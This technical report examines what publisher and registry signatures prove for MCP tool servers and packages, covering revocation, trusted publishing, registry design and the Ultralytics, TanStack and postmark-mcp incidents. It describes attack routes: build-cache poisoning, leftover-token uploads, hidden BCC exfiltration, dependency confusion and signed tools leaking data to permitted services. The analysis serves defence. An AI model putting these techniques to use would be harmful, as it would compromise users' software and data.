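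The verifier also has to decide whether signatures made before a key was revoked are still valid. If the publisher retired the key routinely, signatures made before its retirement can stay valid. If someone stole the key, the verifier should reject anything signed after the theft. To do this it needs a trustworthy signing time, because a thief can write any date into an attestation. When nobody knows the date of the theft, the safe choice is to reject everything the key signed and ask for new signatures.

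A verifier can also query a revocation service at the moment of use. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), an individual's proposal for signing MCP messages and tool definitions, requires this at the highest of its five trust levels. The verifier learns of a stolen key sooner this way, but the operator must decide whether to block servers when the revocation service is down.

### Trusting the first key seen

Some software avoids setting up a trust root by remembering the first key it sees for each signer and warning the user if the key later changes. This is easy for users, and it protects people who start before an attack. But if the first key belongs to an attacker, the software will accept the attacker's releases from then on and will warn the user if it later sees the real publisher's key.

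Stored digests have the same weakness. In Sharif's design, clients keep a digest of each tool definition, but the higher trust levels also require a credential from an authority the client already trusts. A credential that a server signs for itself always counts as the lowest level, whatever level it lists.

A first sighting is more reliable if the verifier can check that other users received the same thing. The Go programming language has a public database of digests for every publicly available module, and its installer checks each download against it. According to Google's *Supply chain security for Go part 2* (2023), this ensures that all users see the same code for a given version. An attacker therefore can't send one victim a different copy. A matching digest doesn't show that the code is harmless, though, and BoostSecurity's *Don't Go with the flaw* concludes that Go guarantees "integrity,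 not trust".

For a tool server, it is safer to get the first key from somewhere other than the server or its download page. The key could ship with the host application, as TUF's root keys do, or come from the organisation's own security team.

### One key in two roles

The same key may appear twice in a verifier's trust root, for example as a registry and as a scanner. Under in-toto's pseudocode, verifying one signature from that key returns both names. That single signature then satisfies a policy that requires approval from two parties.

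TUF avoids part of this problem by allowing only one signature per key, so nobody can reach a threshold by signing repeatedly with the same key. It permits a repository to use one key for everything but calls that insecure.

A company that both distributes and scans servers may legitimately hold both roles. The verifier can accept its key for both, as long as each claim has a separate attestation of the right type. The verifier should then count the company as one signer and tell the user that both claims depend on the same key. If a list names one key as both the publisher and the auditor of the same package, the verifier should treat the list as a mistake and refuse to load it.

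To tell whether two signatures come from the same signer, a verifier must compare the keys themselves, since one key can appear under two names. For Sigstore, the verifier must compare identities instead, because Sigstore creates a new key for each signature, even when the signatures come from the same workflow. Neither comparison can show whether two signers belong to the same company, which the section on auditors discusses.

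### Do package managers actually check?

None of this helps if the software that installs the package doesn't check. In *Package managers have an integrity problem*, Ryan (2026) tested 25 popular package managers for the security firm Trail of Bits. Ryan ran each one in an isolated container and routed its traffic through a program that simulated a hacked repository by inserting malicious code into well-known packages on their way to the container. The attack succeeded if the code ran. Ryan used each package manager's default settings and assumed that the attacker controlled the public-facing servers but had no private signing keys.

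The results depended heavily on lockfiles, which record the exact versions a project uses and often their digests:

| Did it detect the tampering? | Number | Package managers |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, for every package | 2 | Go, vcpkg |
| Yes, if the project has a lockfile | 9 | Bun, Bundler, Cargo, npm, pnpm, Poetry, SwiftPM, uv, Yarn |
| Only with a lockfile and extra steps | 5 | Conda, Gradle, Pip, NuGet, Pub |
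| No, or not applicable | 9 | CocoaPods, Composer, Conan, cpanminus, Gem, Maven, PowerShellGet, PSResourceGet, R |

Signature checking was weaker than digest checking. Only Go checked signatures by default. Six others, including npm, could check them if the user configured them to, and nine had missing or incomplete checks. The remaining nine had no signatures to check. One of these was vcpkg, which shows that a package manager can detect this kind of tampering without signatures if it has a reliable source of digests.

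These results matter for local tool servers because many are npm or Python packages. A host often downloads and starts such a server with a single command, outside any project with a lockfile, so even npm's default protection may not apply. A signature on calendar-tools would not protect a user whose installer didn't check it. Until installers run the seven steps, the host has to run them itself or use a separate tool that does.

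A check can also fail to run after it has been switched on. *Unfinished Work in Package Security* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes how a contributor to Nx, a software build tool, installed a malicious package in May 2026, 77 minutes after its release. The project had a rule against installing anything less than seven days old, but it used an older version of the package manager pnpm that didn't support the rule and skipped the check. The attackers stole credentials that contributed to a malicious release of an Nx extension a week later.

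A verifier should therefore report which checks it ran as well as the outcome. In the example from *in toto attestations*, Sigstore's command-line tool, cosign, lists the checks it performed on the signatures and certificates before it prints the Statement.

### Where MCP standards stand

MCP has no standard for signing or attesting servers. Metere's design is SEP-2809, one of the numbered Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs) through which the project makes changes. The Model Context Protocol security group listed it as a draft in June 2026. It was not in the project's index of accepted and final proposals in late November, so it is not part of the standard. No title in that index mentions signing or attestation. The closest entries cover security requirements for installing local servers and a way to discover servers over the web.

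The large revision of July 2026 did not fill the gap. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) lists stronger authorisation for web connections and a move away from stored sessions among the revision's main changes. Authorisation establishes what a user may do on a server, not whether the host should trust the server. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the revision moved security enforcement from the protocol to the people who build and run the systems.

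The revision also affects SEP-2809. Metere's paper, from early June, lets a server send its signed document from a web address or during the opening handshake. The protocol has since dropped the handshake, but the web address still works. The paper also contradicts itself. According to its text, verifiers should ignore unknown fields, but its formal schema forbids those fields. A program that follows the text and one that follows the schema could therefore reach different results for the same document.

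Other proposals cover related problems. Sharif's proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the IETF and that expires after six months. vaaraio (2026) has written software for SEP-2787, a proposal to attest individual tool calls instead of servers. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies a program that sits between hosts and servers and compares each tool's description and schema with a stored digest.

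The security group has also left open whether supply-chain integrity belongs in the protocol, the registry or a companion standard. Metere argues for the protocol. Any company can add a signed document to its own servers today, but other companies' hosts can't find or read it without a shared format, and only the project that owns the specification can set one for everyone. The argument is strongest for remote servers, which give the user no package to check.

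For local packages, a companion standard looks like the better choice. in-toto, SLSA and TUF already define the records and how to handle keys, so the standard would mostly need to specify which record type each role uses and a common format for trust roots. Registries could then require publishers to supply these records, but a registry rule alone would not cover any server that users install from elsewhere. The June charter assigned no one to lead this topic.

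## What does a publisher's valid signature establish?

The publisher's signature on calendar-tools 2.3.1 passed every check in the previous section. Concluding from this that the release "came from the real project" would combine three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with this key signed these bytes | A plain signature | The key may belong to a stranger or a thief |
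| This account or workflow published them | A publish attestation | The workflow may have uploaded a file made elsewhere |
| This build system made them from this commit | Build provenance | The commit may be malicious, or an attacker's code may have run during the build |

A plain signature supports only the first claim. PyPI's publish attestation supports the second, but it doesn't show that the workflow built the file, because a workflow can upload a file it downloaded ready-made. Nesbitt found that the ready-built file for pip 26.2.2, a recent release of Python's own installer, has one publish attestation and no build provenance. A tool server from PyPI can therefore have a valid attestation but no signed record of its build.

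npm's provenance supports the third claim. npm issues it only for builds on cloud-hosted machines, and the package's stated repository has to match the public repository that the build used. A publisher can't build a file on a laptop and have npm list it as the product of a public commit.

### How ToolHive checks a server's origin

ToolHive, Stacklok's software for running MCP servers in containers, compares a server's signature and provenance with a list of expected values. Stacklok publishes the list for GitHub's MCP server:

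| Field | Expected value | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | GitHub's own `github-mcp-server` | A copy built in someone else's repository |
| Workflow | `docker-publish.yml` | A different workflow in the same repository |
| Build machine | Hosted by GitHub | A machine that the publisher runs and could tamper with |
| Certificate issuer | GitHub's identity service for workflows | An identity from some other service |

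A fifth field gives the address from which ToolHive fetches Sigstore's own keys.

If all the values match, the user has good evidence for the second claim and some for the third. The list contains no commit or branch, so the values would also match a build from an abandoned branch. Omitting those details is reasonable because the list has to stay valid after the next release, but a user who wants to know which source code went into an image has to read the commit from the provenance.

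The expected values come from Stacklok's own registry of servers. This spares users from researching each publisher, but they rely on Stacklok to have chosen the right repository. By default, ToolHive only warns about a server that fails the check. For production use, Stacklok recommends the strict setting, which blocks the server.

### Trusted publishing

Many projects upload releases automatically, and the older way to do this is to store an API token, a long-lived credential much like a password, in the build system. Anyone who copies the token can publish from anywhere until somebody cancels it. Trusted publishing removes the stored token. Braden (2026) summarises the method in *Trusted Publishing in SwiftPM*, a proposal to add it to the package manager for the Swift programming language:

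1. The maintainer registers the repository and workflow that may publish the package.
2. When the workflow runs, the site that hosts the code gives it a short-lived token containing the names of the repository and workflow.
3. The workflow sends this token to the registry with the new release.
4. The registry accepts the release only if the names match the maintainer's settings.

The registry checks the token once, at upload, and users never see it. They can check the publisher's identity later only if there is also an attestation, and Nesbitt notes that some registries offer trusted publishing without one. A verifier therefore cannot test a project's statement that it uses trusted publishing.

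A repository name can also pass to someone other than its original owner. Zorz (2026) describes in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* how anyone who claimed an abandoned repository name on GitHub could publish to the packages that still listed it as a trusted publisher. This weakness led npm to set its 48-hour limit on unvalidated settings. ToolHive's list also identifies the repository by its web address, but that address belongs to GitHub itself, so nobody is likely to take it over.

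### When an attacker gets into the build

Trusted publishing uses the workflow's identity as the credential. An attacker who can run code inside the workflow can therefore get a release signed like any other, without stealing a signing key.

This happened in December 2024 to Ultralytics, a widely used Python package for computer vision. Attackers published four versions that contained software for mining cryptocurrency. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) describes two separate routes, and Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) gives the dates:

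| Versions | Published | Route | Attestations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | 4 and 5 December | The project's real release workflow | Valid |
| 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 | 7 December | Direct upload with an API token | None |

For the first two versions, the attackers tampered with a cache of files that GitHub keeps between runs to speed up builds. The release workflow loaded the altered files and built them into the package. The attestations correctly identified the project's workflow as the publisher. For the other two versions, the attackers used an API token that was still available to the workflow. PyPI thinks the token may have been left over from before the project adopted trusted publishing.

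Requiring every Ultralytics release to have an attestation from the project's workflow would have blocked the second pair but allowed the first. Version 8.3.41 was available for about 12 hours, so people would still have had plenty of time to install it.

The company's chief executive said the attack had "bypassed PyPI provenance signing". William Woodruff of Trail of Bits, which helped build PyPI's attestations, disputed this, noting that the attestations were valid, according to the software security company Socket. Woodruff's description is more accurate for the first pair, because nobody got around the signing process, which recorded a real run of the real workflow. The second pair had no attestations to bypass, and installers at the time didn't require any.

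The attestations did help the investigators narrow their search considerably. They showed that the first releases had come through the workflow, so the malicious code had to be in the source repository or enter during the build. This led the investigators to the cache. The later versions had no attestation and no matching activity in the repository, so the investigators could tell that the attacker had switched to a token.

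SLSA (2026) describes a larger attack in May 2026 that used a similar route against TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. One of the project's workflows ran code from outside contributors with the repository's privileges. The attackers used it to plant files in the shared cache, and the release workflow loaded them. The planted code then read the release workflow's identity token from memory and published 84 malicious releases across 42 packages directly to npm. All of them had valid provenance for the correct repository and workflow. The malicious code later spread to more than 170 packages, including some from other companies.

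Several reports said the releases had met SLSA's Build Level 3, but SLSA disagrees. npm's provenance reaches Level 2, where a hosted platform runs the build and signs the record, so an outsider can't forge a record from a repository they don't control. Level 3 also requires the platform to isolate builds from each other and keep its signing secrets out of their reach. A platform that did both would have prevented this attack, because one workflow could not have poisoned another's cache.

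The TanStack provenance records named the expected builder, repository and workflow, so even stricter matching like ToolHive's would have accepted them. The workflow's tests had caught a problem, though, and both runs that published malicious packages ended in failure. Standard tools for checking provenance don't look at whether the run succeeded. SLSA points out that an alert for releases from failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes.

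An independent rebuild of the same commit, on separate machines without the poisoned cache, gives stronger evidence. If the project's builds are reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces the same bytes, a different result means that something else got into the original. This detects only tampering during the build, because rebuilding a malicious commit reproduces the malicious package.

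Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* that the security firm CloudSEK linked a campaign in September 2026 to another compromised npm package with valid provenance.

### What npm and GitHub changed in 2026

GitHub, which owns npm, has changed several defaults that these attacks relied on. Two of its engineers, Ose and Steindler (2026), collected the changes from March to July in *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*. The change most relevant here stops workflows that outsiders can trigger from writing to the shared cache, though they can still read it, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026). GitHub's standard step for fetching source code also refuses to fetch outsiders' code in the situations that attackers most often exploit, unless the project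 explicitly allows it.

Both changes make valid provenance somewhat more reliable, because an attacker has fewer ways into the workflow that produces it. They apply automatically, even to many projects whose maintainers don't know about the problem. They don't raise npm's provenance to Level 3, which requires isolation in every case.

Staged publishing goes further: when the workflow submits a new version, npm holds it until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor, such as a code from a phone. An attacker then has to break into the workflow and get past the maintainer. If TanStack had used it, the 84 releases would have waited for a maintainer's approval, and the maintainer might well have wondered why a failed run had produced so many. Approval adds less protection when the malicious code is hidden in a release that the maintainer expected to make, because few people inspect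 the built package before approving it.

For projects that still depend on tokens, GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) introduces a kind that can submit a version for approval but can't publish it. A thief could still use one to mark versions as deprecated or change which version a label such as "latest" refers to. Starting in January 2027, npm aims to block direct publishing with tokens that skip the second login factor. That would close the kind of route the Ultralytics attackers used for their second batch, at least on npm.

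Other changes protect the publisher's account and the user's machine. npm now blocks important accounts from publishing for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that the new version of npm no longer runs a dependency's installation scripts unless the project allows them. This protects tool servers less than it does other packages, because the host starts the server's main program soon after installation, so an attacker can put malicious code there instead.

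InfoQ describes a debate among programmers over whether GitHub should have let authors sign packages with their own keys, as Linux distributions do. One supporter argued that a 72-hour delay would not have prevented a takeover. This person had bought a package author's expired email domain for eight dollars, which made it possible to reset the author's password. An opponent replied that a compromised build system would sign malicious packages too. A key the author keeps off the build system protects against a stolen account, but it does little if the author signs whatever the build system produces.

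InfoQ also observes that the strongest protections, trusted publishing and staged publishing, remain optional. A verifier can't assume that a publisher uses either.

### The postmark-mcp case

In the Ultralytics and TanStack attacks, outsiders abused a real project's identity. A publisher can also be dishonest from the start, or turn dishonest later. The best-known example among tool servers is postmark-mcp, an npm package that let AI agents send email through Postmark.

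Postmark said in its statement on the incident that the postmark-mcp package impersonated it and that it had never published its own MCP server on npm. The security firm Koi, whose software flagged the package, found that the publisher had copied the code from Postmark's official repository and released it under the same name. Koi describes the publisher as a software engineer in Paris with a real name and a history of legitimate projects on GitHub. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) identifies the npm account as phanpak, which owned 31 other packages.

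The first 15 versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added a line that put an outside address in the blind-copy field of outgoing mail, so the publisher received a copy and neither the sender nor the recipient saw anything unusual. In the code that Snyk reproduced from version 1.0.18, the line appears in the tool that sends ordinary messages but not in the one that sends template-based messages.

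The accounts disagree about how long the publisher spent building trust. Koi writes that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious. Snyk dates the first version to 15 September 2025 and version 1.0.18 to 17 September, which leaves at most two days for all the harmless versions. Snyk's dates are more convincing because they are more specific. Koi's estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day is a guess, based on 1,500 downloads a week and the assumption that a fifth of them were in active use.

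Neither company mentions a signature on the package. If the publisher had signed every version with the same identity, the signature on 1.0.16 would have been as valid as the one on 1.0.15, and a client that stored the first key it received would have detected no change. A signature over the tool definitions would not have helped either. The only notable difference Snyk found between 1.0.15 and 1.0.18 was in the code that assembles the message, so the names and descriptions that the model reads had stayed the same.

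A signature could still have exposed the impersonation if the verifier had known which signer to expect. If someone had already written a ToolHive-style entry for Postmark's official repository, a verifier using it would have rejected every version of the impostor's package, including the harmless ones. But Postmark had not published its MCP server on npm, so a user who searched there had no genuine signature to compare with the impostor's.

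The details inside the package didn't help either. Snyk found that the author field gave a different name from the npm account's, and that version 1.0.18 was labelled 1.0.14 inside the package. A publisher can write anything in these fields, whether or not the package is signed.

Build provenance would have linked version 1.0.16 to a public commit containing the new line. That would have given people another chance to notice the line, but only if someone read the commit.

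### Signed tools that leak data

Postmark-mcp sent its copies to a strange address, so a rule limiting where the server could send mail might have caught it. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, the November 2026 paper, tests a harder case, in which a properly signed tool leaks data to a destination it is allowed to use.

In the main example, the tool reads text from scanned documents by sending them to an outside service. The user lets that service see invoices but not personnel files. The agent gives the tool a salary sheet for a task that doesn't involve the service. Later, it gives the tool an invoice to send, and hidden code in the tool adds the salary data to the request. The tool's signature is valid, and the request goes to a permitted destination.

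Aun and colleagues ran such a tool under MCPGuard-Dynamic, Meta's open-source software for restricting which files and network addresses an MCP tool can reach. With its operating-system controls switched on, MCPGuard blocked every direct transfer to an address outside the allowed list. The scanning tool still leaked data in all three trials under each of the seven configurations. MCPGuard controls where a program may connect and isn't meant to check which documents are in each request, so these leaks aren't a bug in it.

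A separate, larger experiment compared six levels of protection. Aun and colleagues wrote 52 signed releases with hidden code for five MCP servers, which handled documents, databases, web requests, code checking and mail. All the releases passed the signature check and did their advertised jobs. The protected files contained random marker strings, and a monitor counted a leak when a marker reached a destination not cleared to receive it. They ran each of 51 attack cases three times at every level, for 153 runs per level.

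| Protection | Runs with a detected leak | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check with a pinned key | 114 | 74.5% |
| The same, plus sensitivity labels on tool outputs | 108 | 70.6% |
| The same, plus limits on files and destinations | 51 | 33.3% |
| The same, plus a fresh process for every call | 15 | 9.8% |
| Germline execution without separate copies | 9 | 5.9% |
| Full germline execution | 0 | 0% |

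The signature check accepted every release, so something else must explain why a quarter of the runs in the first row had no detected leak. In six of the 114 runs with a leak, the agent itself had passed on the data, so the tool caused the other 108. Every release in the experiment was malicious by design, so the percentages don't estimate how common malicious tools are.

Aun and colleagues propose germline execution, in which the host loads the signed tool into a clean process that never receives user data. For each call, the host makes temporary copies of that process, one for each group of destinations with the same access rights. It gives each copy only the data that its destinations may see, and deletes the copies afterwards. In the example, the copy that contacts the scanning service never receives the salary sheet, so the hidden code has no salary data to add. Without this separation,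 when a single copy held all the data for a call, some attacks still succeeded (fifth row of the table).

The method doesn't depend on recognising malicious code, which is an advantage because other checks often missed such code. When Aun and colleagues disguised the code of the 52 releases, a code scan flagged only one, and a trial run with three calls flagged 28.

They also prove that a request to a destination can't depend on the contents of any item that the destination isn't allowed to see. The proof assumes that the copies have no hidden way to communicate, that the original process contains no user data, and that the operating system, the program that passes on the requests and the user's access rules are all correct. Details such as file names count as public, so a secret in a file name isn't protected. The proof doesn't cover information that a tool might signal through the timing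 of its requests. It also covers only leaks, so a tool could still delete a file that it had permission to delete.

The test results are also limited because Aun and colleagues wrote both the attacks and the defence, and their monitor could find only markers in encodings it knew how to read. The proof makes the zero more convincing than the tests alone would. The overhead looks modest for simple calls, at 10 to 49 milliseconds when one copy is enough, and an agent completed all seven of its test tasks under the method. But the host can't copy a remote service, so it has to assume that a reply from one may contain anything the service was ever allowed to see. In the tests, this assumption also blocked some harmless actions.

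### What a known signer makes possible

A publisher's signature still protects well against substitution. Someone who alters calendar-tools on a download server can't produce the publisher's signature for the altered file, and an impostor who registers a similar name can't produce provenance from the real repository. Many attacks on package users take one of these two forms, and a verifier that checks for the expected publisher stops them before the code runs.

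A signature also attributes a release to an identity, which may be a workflow or a key. Finding the person responsible can take further work, as it did with Ultralytics. The attribution can remain on record even after the publisher deletes the package. When Koi contacted the publisher of postmark-mcp, the publisher didn't reply and deleted the package from npm. If the publisher had signed with Sigstore, the transparency log would still contain the digest and the signer's identity for each version. Investigators could then have confirmed that a copy on a victim's machine was the file this identity had signed, and searched the log for the signer's other releases.

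Revocation depends on specifying which versions are affected. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of harmful packages, lists postmark-mcp as malicious from version 1.0.16 onwards. Deleting the package from npm did not remove it from the machines where people had installed it, so a host would need to check such a list each time it started a server, not only at installation.

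Whether to block a version or a signer depends on what went wrong. A verifier that stopped trusting the Ultralytics workflow would have rejected the repaired releases along with the malicious ones, so it made more sense to block the bad versions and let the project secure its build. With postmark-mcp, the publisher was the problem, and blocking only 1.0.16 would have left that publisher free to release another version or change one of the 31 other packages.

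The publisher's signature on calendar-tools 2.3.1 comes with build provenance, which names the release workflow and a commit beginning with 4f0a. The user therefore has evidence for all three claims in the first table, but no assurance that the code is safe to run. To check the code, a reviewer can compare this commit with the one for version 2.3.0, if that version also has provenance, and see what changed in the source. Rebuilding the package from the newer commit would then test whether the published file contains anything that the source does not.

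## What does a registry's valid signature establish?

The registry countersigned calendar-tools 2.3.1 after the publisher had signed it. A registry that signs a package may be claiming up to three things: that it accepted these exact bytes, that the account that uploaded them was entitled to use the package's name, and that it reviewed the contents. The first two claims are common because a registry already has to keep track of files and accounts. Neither implies a review, since a registry can store a file and check the uploader's login without opening the file.

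The registry's record for calendar-tools is evidence that the registry published this file as version 2.3.1. The record contains nothing about a review. It also doesn't show how the registry checked the account, so anyone who wants to know has to read the registry's documentation.

### What npm, Debian and PyPI vouch for

npm signs the packages on its public registry with its own key. According to npm's *About ECDSA registry signatures*, this protects against an attacker who controls a mirror or proxy, a server that passes on copies of packages. If a company's proxy has swapped a package for another file, the signature won't match.

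The signature does not protect against npm itself. In a post about its previous signing system, npm warned that a valid signature could not rule out tampering by the registry at publication, and added, "You still have to trust us." Nesbitt also points out that a release uploaded with a stolen token gets the same registry signature as a genuine one.

Users check these signatures with a separate command, `npm audit signatures`, which npm tells them to run after installing packages. The command reports an error if a package from a registry that supports signatures doesn't have one, because an attacker may have removed it. A host would need to run the command after installing a tool server and before starting it. The command can also check signatures from private registries that provide them.

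Debian's signature supports a stronger claim. Debian, a Linux distribution, builds packages on its own machines from source code that vetted packagers upload, then signs the result. npm and PyPI accept files from anyone with an account, and the author may have built them anywhere. A verifier should therefore record in its trust root what each registry does before it signs.

PyPI is careful to claim only that a file's digest is linked to a publisher. Beside a file with a publish attestation, its website displays: "PyPI verified that this artifact, at this checksum, originated from the publisher listed below." PyPI's documentation mentions that the registry or outside auditors could sign packages too, but for now PyPI accepts only trusted publishers' identities as signers.

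One page with this wording is PyPI's *mcp-verify* (2026). The package is a placeholder, although its name suggests a tool for checking MCP servers. Language models sometimes invent plausible package names, which attackers then register, and someone registered this one first to prevent that. Both of its files have attestations, and PyPI labels the release "Full provenance". The label is correct, but it doesn't mean that the package does what its name suggests. PyPI also warns on the page that it is "not a service for auditing" packages.

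### Dependency confusion

A package's source registry matters when the user's software can download from several. Many companies keep internal packages in a private registry and get everything else from a public one. In a dependency confusion attack, the software installs a package from the wrong registry because it has the same name as the intended package.

McCann gives the example of a company, Acme, that keeps a package called `@acme/utils` in its private registry. An attacker learns the name from a leaked build log and publishes a package with the same name and a higher version number on the public registry. Acme's build software checks both registries and installs the higher version. Alex Birsan demonstrated the attack in 2021 against Apple, Microsoft, PayPal and more than 30 other organisations.

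A valid signature from the public registry would not expose this attack, because the attacker did upload the file and, if nobody else had claimed the name there, was entitled to it. The verifier has to check that the signature came from the right registry.

Most existing defences are settings that tell the package manager which registry to use for which package names. McCann objects that these settings fail silently. If a line is missing or another setting overrides it, the package manager goes back to querying the wrong registry, and the installed package contains no evidence of where it came from.

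Tool servers are easy to misconfigure in this way. In Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, an example command for starting a private server is `npx -y @acme/mcp --registry` followed by the address of the company's registry. Without the `--registry` option or another setting that supplied the address, npx would look for `@acme/mcp` on the public npm registry and run whatever it found.

### McCann's dual-signature design

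McCann's solution is to put signed evidence of the registry inside each package and have the installer check it:

1. The registry creates a key pair. It publishes the public key with a list of the namespaces it is responsible for. A namespace is a prefix that a group of packages shares, such as `@acme`.
2. The publisher signs a manifest that contains the package's name, version and source file digests. This can happen offline.
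3. When the publisher uploads the package, the registry checks the signature against the key it has on file for that publisher. It recomputes the digest from the source files and confirms that the publisher may use the namespace. It may also scan the code.
4. The registry signs a statement that contains its own identity, the manifest's digest, the time of acceptance, and which checks it ran and their results.
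5. The user's project file names the registry with authority over each namespace and pins the fingerprint of that registry's key. The installer asks only that registry for packages in the namespace and rejects any that another registry signed.

In the Acme example, the attacker's package would carry the public registry's signature. Acme has pinned its private registry's key for `@acme`, so the installer would reject the package even if it had downloaded it.

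The list of checks in the registry's statement is especially useful because it lets a verifier see whether the registry confirmed only the publisher's right to the name or also scanned the code. The signature alone doesn't show which checks the registry ran.

The installer can check a package at six levels:

| Level | What the installer checks | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. File integrity | Each source file against its digest in the manifest | Nobody changed an individual file |
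| 2. Artifact identity | One digest computed over all the source files | This is the exact version that the manifest describes |
| 3. Publisher authenticity | The publisher's signature on the manifest | The publisher signed this manifest |
| 4. Envelope integrity | The compressed archive against a stored digest | The archive matches that digest |
| 5. Registry attestation | The registry's signature and any pinned fingerprint | A particular registry distributed the package |
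| 6. Lineage (optional) | A link to an outside record of the package's development | The history in that record is intact |

Each level gives its own result, so the installer can report, for example, that the publisher's signature is valid but the registry's fingerprint is wrong. Neither party's signature covers the stored archive digest that level 4 relies on, so an attacker could replace the archive and the digest together and still pass that level. Levels 1 and 2 would still detect any change to the source files.

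By default, the installer runs only levels 1 to 3. Levels 4 and 5 require a strict mode, and level 6 requires a full mode. McCann contradicts this by also writing that the system verifies the registry's signature on every install. The discrepancy matters because level 5 is the check that detects a package from the wrong registry. Without it, the attacker's `@acme/utils` could pass the first three levels with the attacker's own signature, unless the installer already knew which publisher to expect. Running level 5 by default would add little time, since McCann measured a typical total of one to two milliseconds for a small package.

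### What the design assumes and excludes

In McCann's threat model, the attacker can publish under any unprotected name, learn the names of private packages, alter the package manager's settings and run a fake registry. But the attacker can't break into the company's private registry, steal a signing key or change files in transit.

McCann derives from these assumptions that an attack on a namespace with a pinned registry has zero probability of success. An attacker would need the private registry's key to produce the right signature, and the model excludes key theft.

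The argument has a gap because the pinned registry is a setting, and the model allows the attacker to alter settings. The attacker could delete the `@acme` entry from the project file. The installer would then use the default registry with no fingerprint to compare, so the attacker would not need to steal a key. McCann recommends keeping the fingerprints in a separate protected file, which would stop an attacker from replacing one. But the installer compares fingerprints only for namespaces listed in the project file, so deleting the entry would still disable the comparison. A safer installer would refuse any `@acme` package that didn't match the protected fingerprint, whatever the project file contained.

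The design McCann describes prevents dependency confusion only for users who have configured it, so McCann goes too far in concluding that the attack is a provenance problem and not a configuration problem. As McCann acknowledges, other users get evidence they can examine afterwards. This still improves on today's packages, because a company that suspected an attack could find out which registry had supplied each installed file.

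The design's scope excludes lookalike package names such as `calender-tools`, insiders with access to the registry's server, and attackers who manipulate a legitimate publisher. McCann's example of manipulating a publisher is the 2024 backdoor in xz-utils, a compression tool whose maintainer was deceived for years. The design also has no way to revoke a stolen key.

A dishonest publisher can also get a countersignature. The publisher's account owned the name postmark-mcp, so a registry using McCann's design would have countersigned the malicious version unless the optional scan had caught the line that copied users' email.

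### How eight ecosystems compare

McCann compared the design with eight existing package ecosystems. None combined mandatory publisher signing, a cryptographic identity for the registry, a mandatory countersignature, and client software that rejects packages from the wrong registry.

| Ecosystem | Package signing | Registry's identity or signature | Enforcement by the user's software |
|---|---|---|---|
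| npm (JavaScript) | Optional, with Sigstore | None listed | None |
| Cargo (Rust) | Separate audit tool only | None | None |
| Hex.pm (Erlang and Elixir) | Signed package record | Repository's name in the signed record | None |
| PyPI (Python) | Sigstore attestations | None | None |
| Go modules | Public database of digests | Transparency log | A setting for the download source |
| Docker and similar images | Separate signing tools | Registry's address in the image name | None |
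| NuGet (.NET) | Author's certificate | Optional countersignature | Not by default |
| Maven (Java) | Optional | None | None |

NuGet comes closest, because its registry can countersign a package that its author has already signed. But the countersignature is optional, and by default NuGet doesn't check it during installation.

The npm entry in McCann's table is wrong. npm's public registry has its own signing key, and npm documents how other registries can provide theirs. The overall finding still holds, because npm doesn't require publishers to sign and leaves signature verification to a separate command. The table also omits Linux distributions, although their users have long been able to list trusted keys for each repository.

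### The official MCP Registry lists packages that others host

npm and PyPI store the packages they distribute. The official MCP Registry, which Model Context Protocol (2025) opened as a preview in September 2025, stores only descriptions of servers. An entry contains a server's name, where to get it and how to start it. For example, an entry for version 1.2.0 of a weather server could point to a package on npm. In its charter, the Model Context Protocol group that runs the registry calls it "a metadata catalog, not a package registry". The registry was still in preview in late November 2026.

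The registry doesn't distribute the package, so it has no record of which bytes a user received and couldn't vouch for them. For servers in the MCPB format, which packs a server into a single file, the entry must include the file's SHA-256 digest. But the registry leaves it to the client that installs the file to check the digest, so the digest is the publisher's claim, even though it appears in the registry's record.

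What the registry does check is the publisher's right to a name. It offers three ways to prove this, according to its authentication guide:

| Proof | Example of a name it allows |
|---|---|
| Control of a GitHub account | `io.github.alice/weather-server` |
| A public key in the domain's DNS records | `com.example/weather-server` |
| A public key in a file on the domain's website | `com.example/weather-server` |

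With either domain method, the publisher signs a timestamp with a private key, and the registry checks the signature against the public key on the domain. Only an owner of a GitHub organisation can publish under its name. Ordinary membership used to be enough, so any member could have published a server in the organisation's name or overwritten an existing one.

These checks link a server to an account or a domain, but not to the company its name may suggest. The publisher of postmark-mcp could have listed the package under a personal GitHub account, and the registry would have been right to accept the proof. A careful user might then have noticed that the listed name wasn't based on Postmark's domain.

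The registry also checks whether the publisher controls the package. For example, a container image must contain an annotation with the same server name as the entry.

The registry's moderation covers much less than a security review would. Under Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, the maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work. They don't remove servers with bugs or security vulnerabilities, and they advise users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The registry relies on package registries and downstream directories to scan the code. PyPI, one such package registry, removes malicious packages when it finds them but doesn't guarantee that any package is safe. A server can therefore appear in the MCP Registry and on PyPI without anyone having reviewed it. Some directories, including Anthropic's, do review the servers they list.

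When the maintainers remove a server, they usually mark its entry as deleted and leave the details accessible. They expect marketplaces to copy the registry's entries, perhaps once an hour, and users to find servers through those marketplaces. A marketplace that ignored the deletion mark could keep offering a server that the maintainers had removed for malware.

The registry's documentation describes no signature on its entries. The keys in the authentication guide belong to publishers, who use them to log in. The working group's charter lists login methods, name ownership and moderation as part of its trust work, but not signing. A user who finds a server through a marketplace therefore cannot use a signature to check that the entry matches the official one.

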